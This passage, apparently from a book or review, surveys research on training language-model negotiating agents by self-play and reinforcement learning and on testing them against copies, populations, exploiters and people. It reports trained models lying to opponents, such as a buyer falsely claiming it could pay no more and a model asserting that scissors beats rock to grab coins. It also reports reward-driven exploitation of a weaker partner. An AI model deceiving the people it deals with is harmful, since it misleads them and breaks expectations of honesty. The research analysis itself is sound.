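| What the neighbour believes | Chance of retaliation | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| "This could be anyone" | 60% | −0.01 |
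| "This is the bot" | 20% | +0.03 |

In an anonymous game, the agent benefits from human players' reputation, and the neighbour doesn't attack. Once the neighbour realises the agent is a bot, attacking becomes worthwhile.

The 2024 games with Cicero suggest that people treat a suspected bot differently. The players knew bots were taking part, and they became good at spotting them. They marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 of roughly 5,150), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 of about 2,280). Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied more to Cicero because they believed it held no grudges.

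An anchored agent can be hard to exploit even when people know it is a bot. Gray and colleagues invited the top two finishers from the 2017 world championship to play repeatedly against six copies of SearchBot, knowing they were bots. Over 35 games, the two players' average score was 5.7%, compared with 22.5% against six copies of the imitation policy. Their score may have been low partly because each faced six identical agents alone. But SearchBot also samples its moves from the equilibrium it computes, which makes it harder to predict than an agent that nearly always picks the single best move.

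If people will know which player is the bot, the trainer can make the planner calculate as if the other players know the agent's real λ, so that its plans no longer depend on their fear of an angry reply.

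## Training language models to negotiate with each other

Unlike an agent trained from scratch, a language model can already make offers, ask for concessions and refuse as people do, so its copies can start talking right away. Training can still change how they talk. If a model practises only with copies of itself, both sides can pick up the same odd habit without losing points.

Human feedback also influenced these models more than it did DORA. Nobody rated their bargaining during the training described here, but developers had already trained chat models such as GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of ordinary answers, which probably made the models more agreeable negotiators.

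### Deal or No Deal

Mike Lewis and colleagues introduced the game *Deal or No Deal* in 2017. Two players divide a total of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the objects, adding up to 10 points. The players exchange messages until one submits a private claim, and the other must then submit a claim without sending another message. If the two claims cover every object exactly once, each player scores the value of what they claimed. Otherwise both score zero.

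Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball. Ann values a book at 1, a hat at 3 and the ball at 1, while Ben values them at 2, 1 and 2.

| Ann takes | Ben takes | Ann scores | Ben scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 books, 1 hat | 1 book, 1 hat, 1 ball | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 hats | 3 books, 1 ball | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 1 book, 2 hats | 2 books, 1 ball | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The first division is equal but wasteful, since both players do better with either of the others. The second and third are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning neither player can gain unless the other loses. Ann and Ben disagree about which of these two to choose.

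Lewis and colleagues trained a small network to imitate human dialogues in this game, then improved it by reinforcement learning against a second copy. They kept the second copy fixed, because when both copies learned, their language drifted away from anything people would write. The reward depends only on the final division. If a garbled sentence gets the right reaction from the other copy, nothing in the reward corrects it. According to Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, the 2017 team also alternated self-play with further training on human dialogues to prevent this drift. (Cicero's team later avoided the problem by leaving conversations out of self-play.)

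The trained agents bargained harder than the imitator. People responded by walking away without a deal more often, so failed negotiations offset some of what the agents gained through tougher terms.

### Self-play with GPT-3.5

Liao and colleagues tried self-play again with a much larger model, GPT-3.5, and without any human dialogues from the game. They also changed the reward to

own score + λ × other player's score.

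With λ = 0, this is the original game, in which the players' interests partly conflict. With λ = 1, each player receives the total and the game is fully cooperative. With λ = −1, the game is zero-sum. In the second division above, Ann's reward would be 6, 14 and −2 respectively.

The training worked like this:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, with only the rules and their own values as instructions.
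2. Each game produces two transcripts, one from each player's side.
3. The program keeps the transcripts with above-average rewards.
4. It trains the model to imitate its own side of those transcripts.
5. The new model returns to step 1, for up to ten rounds.

Crowd workers, paid mostly according to the points they scored, then played 1,175 games with models from different stages of training. The table shows the models' average scores in the two versions that the team tested fully with people.

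| Version and partner | Before training | Best after training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 14 times |
| Original, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 6 times |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 17 times |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 2.5 times |

The increases are much smaller with people, largely because the untrained model did so badly with itself. Two untrained copies agreed on a valid division in only 6.8% of games. They often invented objects or forgot their own values, and each copy's errors confused the other. In the cooperative game, a person could tell the untrained model what to claim, so it scored 4.6 with people, compared with 0.7 with a copy. The final scores are a better comparison. With people, the trained models scored 84% of what they scored with copies in the original game and 96% in the cooperative one.

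This is far better than DORA's record, but the models had mostly learned to complete the game. In the original version, the share of games with people that ended in a valid deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Dividing the average scores by these shares gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after, so most of the improvement came from making more deals. Liao and colleagues also found that, when games with people ended in a deal, scores did not rise with more rounds of training (the correlation was −0.04). Scores did rise when two copies of a model made a deal (0.34), so whatever the copies had learned about getting better terms from each other did not work with people.

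The trained model still missed many good deals. Only 49% of its games with people in the original version ended in a Pareto-optimal division.

Training on a small set of human games improved the model almost as much as self-play did. After training on 300 human games, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 with people, compared with 4.9 for the best model trained by self-play alone, which could use up to 5,000 games. Following the human games with two rounds of self-play raised the score to 5.7.

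### Drift without a private language

GPT-3.5 did not develop a private language in ten rounds, and its messages became more reliable in some ways. By GPT-4's judgment, the share of messages that misstated the model's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an agreement fell from 27% to 6% in the original game. In 2017, by contrast, self-play had increased lying. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to adapt narrowly to each other, and that a model trained on text from many people may already resemble a varied pool of partners.

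Other habits did change. In the cooperative game, conversations between copies grew much longer, because sharing every detail helps and a copy reads every word. Some people didn't read all of the long messages and submitted incompatible claims. The model's scores with people in this game peaked at 11.6 points and fell before the tenth round. After ten rounds, only 64% of games with people ended in a deal, compared with 91% of games between copies. The best possible average is about 15 points, so the model's average score with people was probably no higher than 9.6 by then.

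A model first trained on games played by GPT-4 had the same problem. Between its second and third rounds of self-play in the original game, its score with copies of itself barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6, but its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6.

The clearest failure came in the competitive version, where the model learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that Ann gets two hats and Ben gets three books and a ball. If both are copies of the model, Ann claims the books and ball, Ben claims the hats, and the claims are compatible. If Ben is a person, he also claims the books and ball, and the deal fails. In early trials, about 95% of the model's games with people ended without an agreement, and training did not improve its results against GPT-4 either.

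This happened even though the game was two-player and zero-sum, because training a model to imitate its own winning transcripts doesn't necessarily lead to an equilibrium. Few early games produced a positive reward, so the model had little to learn from, and some of those that did contained swapped claims by chance. In this version, both players get zero if a deal fails. A player who always claims everything can therefore never score below zero, because the two players' claims are compatible only if the other player asks for nothing. Still, a model that can't carry out an agreement it has just made would be useless in a real negotiation.

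### Learning to haggle over a price

When two sides bargain over a price, a computer can work out the profit from the final number, so the reward needs no judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3 as a buyer. The buyer has a private budget B, the seller has a private cost C, and a deal at price P earns the buyer

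R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

With a budget of $60 and a cost of $40, a price of $45 gives the buyer a reward of 15/20 = 0.75. If the budget is below the cost, any deal gives a negative reward, so the buyer should walk away for a reward of zero. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

The buyer practiced against a seller that was the same Qwen3 model without the new training. A program blocked any reply in which the seller would have sold below cost. Without this check, the buyer could have earned its reward by confusing the seller.

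Before training, the buyer's first offers were close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, and for a while many negotiations ended without a deal. It then made more moderate first offers, and later lowered them again while still closing about 90% of the possible deals. On one item with a list price of $70 and a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and agreed to pay $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, rose to $30, falsely said it could go no higher, and got the item for $30. It could have paid $26 more, but the reward counts only the price.

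The team tested the buyer on 128 new products. The hostile sellers were models told to beg, insult the buyer or refuse nearly everything. The table shows average rewards, including results with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the buyer for comparison.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
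| Begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

The buyer's methods clearly worked on more than its training partner, but they worked less well on GPT-5.4. It closed 75% of deals with that seller, while GPT-5.4 as buyer closed 91%. (The paper gives 0.408 both as the buyer's average reward against GPT-5.4 and as its share of the gains in completed deals. With a quarter of deals failing, both can't be right. If the second is correct, the average reward is closer to 0.31, still well ahead of GPT-5.4's.)

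Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the later gains to persuasion. The buyer may also have learned how far models lower their price after repeated low offers, regardless of the messages sent with them. Sending the same offers with neutral messages would help separate the two explanations.

The sellers were all language models. A person might stop replying after a $10 offer for a $70 item, though an aggressive opening offer isn't always a mistake with people. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which Green and Plunkett trained agents on records of eBay bargaining. Those agents did better than people by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer.

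### Rewards that favour closing the deal

Bergemann and colleagues first had five language models bargain with each other in 15,000 negotiations. The most successful seller, OpenAI's o3, opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded enough to close about 96% of the deals that could benefit both sides. The buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got the worst prices and also completed the fewest deals.

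The team then trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, the models imitated negotiations that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had played against itself. In the second, they learned by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. The team ran each negotiation eight times and made the choices from the better runs more probable. They also penalised the models for straying from what they had learned in the first stage. The penalty resembles the one in piKL, but it kept the models close to DeepSeek-R1's way of bargaining instead of a human one.

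The team chose a fixed opponent partly because two models that learn together can settle into a poor pattern that works only between them. It then tested the trained models against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, neither of which had been an opponent in training. The next table shows some of the results for negotiations in which a good deal was possible. The buyer's share is the part of the gap between budget and cost that the buyer kept when it made a deal.

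| Measure | Opponent | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept by 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Share kept by 8B buyer | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Deals closed by 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Deals closed by 14B seller | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms, and reinforcement learning largely undid this. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A seller with a cost of $50 gets zero for its share of the gains whether it accepts an offer of $45 or walks away. Closing a deal can therefore only help its score. In negotiations where no price could suit both sides, the 8B seller made a bad deal with o3-mini 0.25% of the time after imitation and 6.5% of the time after reinforcement learning.

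This explains the 14B seller's results well. After reinforcement learning, it reached a deal in 99% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 and kept 40.2% of the gains in those deals, or about 40% on average across all negotiations. After imitation, it got better terms in the deals it closed, but it closed so few that its average was lower.

After imitation, the 8B buyer closed 69.8% of deals with GPT-4.1 and kept 40.8% of the gains in those deals, or about 28% on average across all negotiations. After reinforcement learning it kept 20.4% of the gains when it closed a deal, so its average could not have exceeded 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. A reward for profit alone would not favour that change. The rest of the reward may have contributed, since up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points came from correctly formatted messages and consistent offers.

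The team plans to penalise deals worse than no deal and to train against several opponents. It did not test the models with people. Both this study and Liu and Chen's used negotiations between one buyer and one seller, so neither included the competition that hurt the RL carrier in the freight market.

### Greedy copies

Self-play can also make a cooperative language model selfish. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using several games, including Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each player secretly receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their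 requests.

| Requests | Winning hand gets | Losing hand gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ask for 10 | 5 coins, worth 50 | 5 coins, worth 5 | 27.5 |
| Winner asks for 10, loser for 0 | 10 coins, worth 100 | nothing | 50 |

Over many rounds, each player has the winning hand about half the time, so both earn nearly twice as much by honestly giving the coins to whoever values them more. In any single round, though, the player with the losing hand gains by asking for coins too.

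Ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play led models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play greedily in all three games tested. In Trust-and-Split, two copies of a model told each other their hands honestly, and then each asked for all the coins. Their English remained usable, but self-play had settled on an equilibrium that was bad for both, because neither copy could gain by becoming generous alone.

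The team also trained a model against a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, set to do little reasoning. The trained model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and ask for the coins, and the opponent often agreed. Almost any person would notice the lie, so the model had learned to exploit a weakness that people don't share.

### Training a model to return favours

To avoid greedy play, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment*. An *advantage* measures how much better a player did after an action than in other runs of the same game. Ordinary training makes an action more probable if the agent's own advantage, A_t, is positive. Leaving out the discounting of distant rounds, the new method uses

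A_t + β B_t Σ A_k.

B_t is the other player's advantage from the same action, the sum covers the agent's advantages in earlier turns, and β weights the second term. Suppose β = 1 and a generous offer has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 1 for the other player. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so the offer becomes more probable. If they add up to −2, the total is −3 and the offer becomes less probable. The agent therefore learns to be generous only when the game has gone well for it.

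The next table shows average scores per round in Trust-and-Split. The "cooperators" are models trained to maximise both players' total score.

| First player | Second player | First scores | Second scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Its own copy | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

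The new agent lost little to greedy players. When paired with a copy of itself, it earned much more than greedy players did. It also took some advantage of cooperative players. When the team froze the agent and trained a second model to score as well as possible against it, the second model learned to cooperate.

During training, the agent played some games against past copies of itself. This was essential in a related game without messages, where agents that played only against their latest copy became greedy. But past copies were not enough on their own, because without the second term in the formula, every run became greedy in all three games.

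The method is unreliable. Agents became greedy in two of its eight runs, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text. All the opponents in these tests were programs, and the scores with "its own copy" can't show whether agents from separate runs would trust each other. The games with cooperators are somewhat more reassuring, because those partners had learned separately and with a different reward. People also return favours, which gives the approach some promise, but they may forgive or retaliate at different times than the agent expects.

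### Simulating the opponent during play

A model can also adapt to its opponent without further training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, prove that no single strategy is best against every opponent in their negotiation games. For instance, an opponent might offer good terms only after hearing one particular argument. Their agent therefore studies each opponent over repeated negotiations:

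1. A second language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays that role.
2. The agent drafts five different strategies, each with a message and an offer.
3. For each draft, the agent and the simulated opponent play the rest of the negotiation.
4. The agent sends the draft that led to the highest reward.

Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times with the full history of earlier negotiations available, but their results mostly stayed flat.

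The team tested the method with Claude, Qwen and Llama models in a price negotiation and an exchange of resources, using each model in two positions per game. Simulation gave a larger average improvement than the other methods in 11 of the 12 cases, although several of the leads were smaller than the margins of error. The opponents were language models, some of which used other methods to adapt.

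Liu, Wang and colleagues show that small errors in predicting each reply add up over a simulated negotiation. If the predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.04 at each of five replies, the estimated value of a plan can be off by as much as 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second model also learns from only a few conversations and otherwise has to guess. When it is unsure, it is instructed to expect a reply that favours the agent. This encourages the agent to try ambitious offers and learn from the results, which makes sense over 20 negotiations. In a single negotiation with a person, a wrong guess would worsen the agent's result, and the agent would have no chance to use what it learned.

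Bergemann and colleagues cite FishBargain, a 2025 language-model bargaining system that Kong and colleagues tested with real sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. It uses separate modules to read prices, plan and write messages. Tests like this could show whether people accept such an agent's offers, but not whether bargaining habits learned in self-play carry over to people, because the system leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

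### How close the models' tactics are to people's

A model that knows English may still not negotiate as people do. In December 2025, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* compared three language models with people at 1,000 points in recorded Diplomacy games. Each model wrote the next message in a player's place. Another language model checked the messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, giving reasons, apologising and reassuring the other player.

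The researchers calculated how often each writer used each of the eight tactics per sentence. They measured the gap between a model and people by the straight-line distance between their two sets of rates, and by the *cosine distance*, which compares only the mix of tactics. The cosine distance is zero if a model uses every tactic half as often as people do.

Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, came closest to people. A version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which specialises in mathematics and code, was the furthest from them. All three models had trouble matching how people share personal thoughts and offer reassurance.

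The researchers then trained the models on 18,420 human messages from stretches of play in which the writer gained supply centres. This brought the models closer to people, but the reported cosine distance changed by only 2.2% for the model furthest from people and 0.7% for the closest.

These distances are rough. On average, the judge agreed only moderately with human experts. It recorded only whether a tactic appeared, and dividing by the number of sentences makes a wordy model seem to use fewer tactics. An average over 1,000 conversations also can't show whether a model reassures an ally at the right moment. The researchers didn't test whether the retrained models won more games, and the link between tactics and success was weak even among people. Discussing moves was the tactic most closely linked to gaining supply centres, but it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those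 gains.

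## Testing an agent before it meets people

Trainers want to find an agent's faults before it negotiates with people, whether it learned from self-play, a pool of programs or human records. Each test catches some faults and misses others. The table lists the tests roughly from least to most expensive.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play score | Invalid moves, garbled messages, deals that even copies can't complete | Habits that work only with copies |
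| Cross-play between separate runs | Arbitrary conventions that differ from run to run | Conventions that all the runs share and people don't |
| Held-out population | Habits that work only with the training opponents | Human behaviour that no program in the population shows |
| Exploiters | Weaknesses that a determined opponent could find | How ordinary people would play |
| Prediction of human moves | Wrong expectations about people | Whether the agent makes good use of its expectations |
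| Games with people | Actual results with those people | Small differences, unless there are hundreds of games |

Predicting human moves takes little work if an archive of games already exists, but a lot if someone has to collect the records first.

### What a self-play score measures

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten language models play 22 social games in which the rules alone decide who wins. In one game, Werewolves, two of the six players are secretly werewolves. They choose victims at night, and by day all the players talk and vote someone out. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves when other models played the villagers, but 37% when the villagers were also GPT-5-mini.

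The difference comes from the villagers, because GPT-5-mini is also good at catching werewolves. As a villager, it cast 77% of its daytime votes for werewolves, compared with 39% expected from random voting and 16% for the weakest model. In self-play, the two sides' win rates add up to 100%, so a model that plays both sides well can't score highly on both.

A weak model can look strong for the same reason. In The Resistance, the game on which Avalon is based, when the small model Qwen2.5-3B played itself, its spies won every game, while GPT-5-mini's spies won 33% of its self-play games. Against other models, the two were about equally good as spies, with ratings of 1,050 and 1,076. Qwen2.5-3B's spies won every self-play game because the model was the worst of all ten at playing the Resistance, the side that opposes the spies.

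Self-play can also exaggerate an improvement. He et al. had GPT-5-mini read ten of its own Werewolves games and write itself a page of advice. With the advice, its werewolves won 67% of games against villagers played by the same model without advice, up from 37%. After three more rounds of playing and revising, their win rate was 50%. The researchers didn't test whether the advice helps against other opponents.

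Self-play is still worth running first, because it quickly shows whether an agent can play at all. In the main SocialGym tournament, the game engine couldn't use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies as written, compared with 11.1% for the smallest model. Liao and colleagues' untrained GPT-3.5 copies rarely reached a valid deal, so they would have failed this test within an hour.

A player that moves at random is another opponent that is easy to set up. Testing against one would have revealed the decline of Singh's network in Territory Paint Wars, which did not show up in the training results. In SocialGym's simplest games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of the ten models scored clearly below a random player. Such a score doesn't always mean that a model played badly against everyone, but it is a good reason to look at its moves.

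### Partners from other training runs

Cross-play between separate runs requires only a second run, and it exposed the clash between the two DORAs. A good result is less informative than a bad one, because two runs of the same method can agree with each other and still confuse everyone else. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25.

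| Agent | With a copy | With other runs of the same method | With other kinds of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play with an extra training task | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules | 23.3 | – | 10.4 |

The off-belief agent scored about ten points lower with other kinds of program than in cross-play between runs, which alone would suggest that it cooperates almost perfectly with strangers. Part of that drop came from very weak partners, including one that moved at random, so no agent could have averaged 24 with the whole pool.

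### A population of programs

A one-against-six test can put the outsider at a disadvantage, so the Diplodocus team also tested its agents in a mixed population. It took eight baseline agents, filled the seats at random and ran 1,000 games. Alliances had to form between different programs, as they do between seven people. The large number of games kept the standard errors to about 1 percentage point.

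The results depend on which programs are in the population, because rankings can be circular. Suppose agent A wins 60% of its games against B, B wins 60% against C, and C wins 60% against A. The three tie if a tester includes each of them once, but A comes first if the tester includes B twice.

| Agent | Average with one each of A, B and C | Average with A, B, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 52.5% |
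| B | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 47.5% |

Gray and colleagues found that their simpler agent scored more than SearchBot against six imitators, but SearchBot did better when the two met. A population full of imitators would therefore favour the simpler agent. The Diplodocus test may have had a similar bias, since most of its baselines planned the way Diplodocus does.

A single Elo rating can't represent a circle. It assumes that A's expected score against B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

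expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

In the example, A, B and C would all get the same rating, so the formula would predict 50% for every pairing when the true figure is 60% or 40%.

Circles may be uncommon in practice. He and colleagues compared their models' actual win rates against stronger, similar and weaker opponents with the rates Elo predicted. The two were within 2 percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. However, these figures combine results from 18 games and several opponents, which could hide a circle among three particular models in one game.

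The choice of game mattered much more. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in Sheriff, a game of smuggling and bribes. When the researchers removed discussion from Werewolves, GPT-5-mini's win rate as the villagers fell from 96% to 30%. Replacing the discussion with a turn for private reasoning didn't help. Trainers therefore need to include conversation when they test an agent that will negotiate in words.

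The scoring rule can also reward the wrong behaviour. In SocialGym's bargaining game, two players repeatedly divide ten tokens, and the player with more tokens at the end wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers below half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% and won 76%. Refusing four tokens makes sense if the aim is to finish ahead of the other player, but a customer who only wants a good deal may be better off with four tokens than with none.

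### The Concordia contest

A contest held in late 2024 tested agents with unfamiliar partners in scenes where the players' interests partly conflict. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe five settings, all played in text:

- merchants haggle over the price of fruit
- friends with different preferences choose a pub
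- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- reality show contestants talk and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each of the 25 teams wrote the code around a language model, including the memory and prompts. Every entry used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team couldn't win by using a better one. The teams first practised on public scenes. The organisers then ran the finished agents in 14 new scenes, with players the teams had not seen. Those players followed patterns such as naive generosity, stubbornness, or cooperating only if others do.

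The organisers tested each agent in two kinds of scene. In "resident" scenes, most of the players were copies of the agent and a few were strangers. In "visitor" scenes, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the strangers' habits. An agent with a private convention should do well as a resident and badly as a visitor.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five clearly did better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenes that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

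The top five entries and the baseline then played one another in a final. The agent that had ranked fourth in the earlier round won, and the earlier leader came last, behind the baseline.

| Agent | Rating in the earlier round | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier leader | 1,588 | 1,433 |
| Winner of the final | 1,564 | 1,561 |
| Baseline | 1,477 | 1,459 |

The earlier leader was only 24 points ahead of the eventual winner, so it should come out ahead in about 53% of comparisons, and the gap could easily be chance. In the final, it was 128 points behind. Its methods may have worked better with the organisers' players than with the other teams' agents. The earlier ranking also depended on how the organisers combined the results. They tried several voting methods that can handle circular results, and the eventual winner's place in that round ranged from second to thirteenth.

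Several teams in the contest reported much higher scores in the practice scenes than in the new ones, probably because they had tuned their agents to the practice scenes. The new scenes were useful because they revealed this fault in the agents. But the contest also had weaknesses. The low scores were partly due to a small model that sometimes wrote nonsense, and stronger models might do much better. Language models also decided what each action led to and how many points it earned, so their mistakes could have affected the results.

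No people took part, and most of the scenes were designed to reward cooperation. The new scenes added only some uncooperative players, so an agent that gives way too easily in a hard negotiation could still have done well.

### Exploiters

A tester can also build an exploiter, an opponent designed to beat the agent being tested, instead of relying on a population of whatever opponents are available. Bakhtin and colleagues built three exploiters for their two-player version of DORA, which had beaten top players. The strongest started with DORA's networks and continued training with DORA's method against a fixed copy of DORA, looking for a best response to that copy instead of an equilibrium.

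| Exploiter | Wins against DORA | Wins against DORA with extra search |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's method, learning new values only | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| A standard reinforcement learning method | 77.0% | – |
| DORA's full method | 90.5% | 85.8% |

For the extra search, DORA ran the double-oracle search from its training during play as well, which helped a little.

The result is only a lower limit on how beatable an agent is, because an exploiter that fails may have been trained badly. If the team had stopped at the standard method, DORA would have looked much safer than it was.

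### How a champion can be so easy to beat

DORA's results against people and against its exploiter can be consistent, because programs can be much stronger than the best human players. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that Go programs can differ by more than 1,000 Elo points even when all of them are better than any person. A 90.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of only about 390 points.

The exploiter also has an easier task than DORA. Both sides in Diplomacy move at the same time, so DORA has to mix its moves in the right proportions to avoid being predictable. Suppose an agent plays Rock 40% of the time and Paper and Scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays Paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%. Always playing Paper is very easy to beat, but it works against this agent because the agent plays Rock too often and never changes its strategy.

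In Diplomacy, a player has an enormous number of possible orders, so many such mistakes can go unnoticed. The exploiter needs to find only one that it can use repeatedly. It also starts with DORA's estimates of each position and can play far more practice games than a person. Even with unlimited practice, the top players didn't find a way to beat DORA reliably.

A trainer therefore has to consider who the agent will meet. A customer who negotiates with it once is unlikely to discover a well-hidden weakness. If thousands of customers use the same agent and share advice online, one of them may find a way to exploit it that the others can copy. Even an unsophisticated customer can exploit an agent that always gives in to a demand for seven units out of ten.

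SearchBot was harder to test this way because it takes several seconds to choose a move. Gray and colleagues therefore trained a fast network to copy it and trained an exploiter against the copy, as Bakhtin and colleagues explain. However, the copy may not share all of SearchBot's weaknesses and may have others of its own. For DORA, the team made the training fast enough to use the real agent.

People can serve as exploiters too. Two expert players each played repeated games against six SearchBots and scored far below an even share, so they evidently found no reliable way to exploit them. Such a test is fairly easy to run because it needs one person per game instead of six. Reporting whether the expert's score rises with practice would be more informative than an average over all the games, which can hide a weakness discovered near the end.

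### Predicting what people do

With records of human games, a trainer can give the agent a position from a game it has not trained on, have it predict what each player will do, and compare the predictions with what they did. This test can show an agent drifting away from human play while its self-play score stays the same, as it did with DORA.

The trainer has to test the agent's predictions of other players' moves separately from its own choice of moves. Diplodocus, for example, follows human habits much less closely than it predicts other players will, so a low match between its moves and human moves could mean that it plays better than people.

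Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 2% of the recorded turns are betrayals.

| Agent | Correct on ordinary turns | Correct on betrayals | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 93.5% |
| B | 94% | 60% | 93.3% |

Agent A has the higher overall accuracy, but most people would prefer agent B to defend their borders. A trainer can reduce this problem by reporting accuracy separately for betrayals, refusals and broken promises, if the archive contains enough of each.

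Even perfect forecasts of the recorded moves wouldn't show how people respond to the agent, because the players in the archive were reacting to other people. If the agent makes offers that nobody in the archive made, the archive contains no responses to them.

### Do tests among programs predict results with people?

In Diplomacy, the population test ranked the agents in almost the same order as the 2022 tournament with people, with the two versions of Diplodocus at the top, then BRBot, then DORA. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only four agents, and most of the programs in the population had learned from human games. In Overcooked, tests with programs and tests with people ranked fictitious co-play and maximum-entropy training in opposite orders.

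Siu and colleagues looked for measurements from games between programs that predict how much people like an AI partner. In their experiment, 241 people played Hanabi with two of eight agents, four games with each, without being told which agents they were. They rated each agent on six statements about teamwork, such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing". The researchers then calculated how strongly these ratings correlated with various measurements. One of the eight agents moved at random, and because everyone disliked it, the results without it are more useful.

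| Measurement | Correlation with ratings, all agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with copies | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other runs of the same method | – | 0.23 |
| Score with other kinds of program | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| How closely the agent's moves and its partner's next moves are linked | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it knows is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

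The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a measurement accounts for. With the random agent excluded, an agent's score with copies of itself accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the best measurement in the table accounts for only 11%. The score with other kinds of program, which seems closest to what people experience, did not predict the ratings. The agents trained with Other-Play and a related method did best with other programs, but people gave them low ratings.

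One reason may be that these two agents made obvious mistakes more often than most. Players could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to tell that the card was unplayable. A few such mistakes can apparently greatly reduce people's trust in an agent without changing its average score much.

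The experiment gives weaker evidence about tests in general than the number of participants suggests. Participants gave hundreds of ratings, but they rated only eight agents, so each measurement among programs had at most eight different values. The comparison between separate runs used only five agents. A different set of agents could change the order of the correlations. Siu and colleagues also had to leave out agents that imitate people, because their developers had not released them.

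An agent that people dislike can still earn a good score in Hanabi, because the players can't change partners. In a negotiation, someone who distrusts the agent may leave or choose another ally, so people's ratings of the agent could matter more. Nobody has run the same experiment with bargaining agents.

### How many games with people are enough?

Games with people are the most direct test, but the results vary widely from game to game. In the 2022 Diplomacy tournament, most agents' averages had a standard error of 4 percentage points after 50 games. The standard error equals the spread of single-game scores divided by the square root of the number of games, so the spread was about

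4 × √50 ≈ 28 points.

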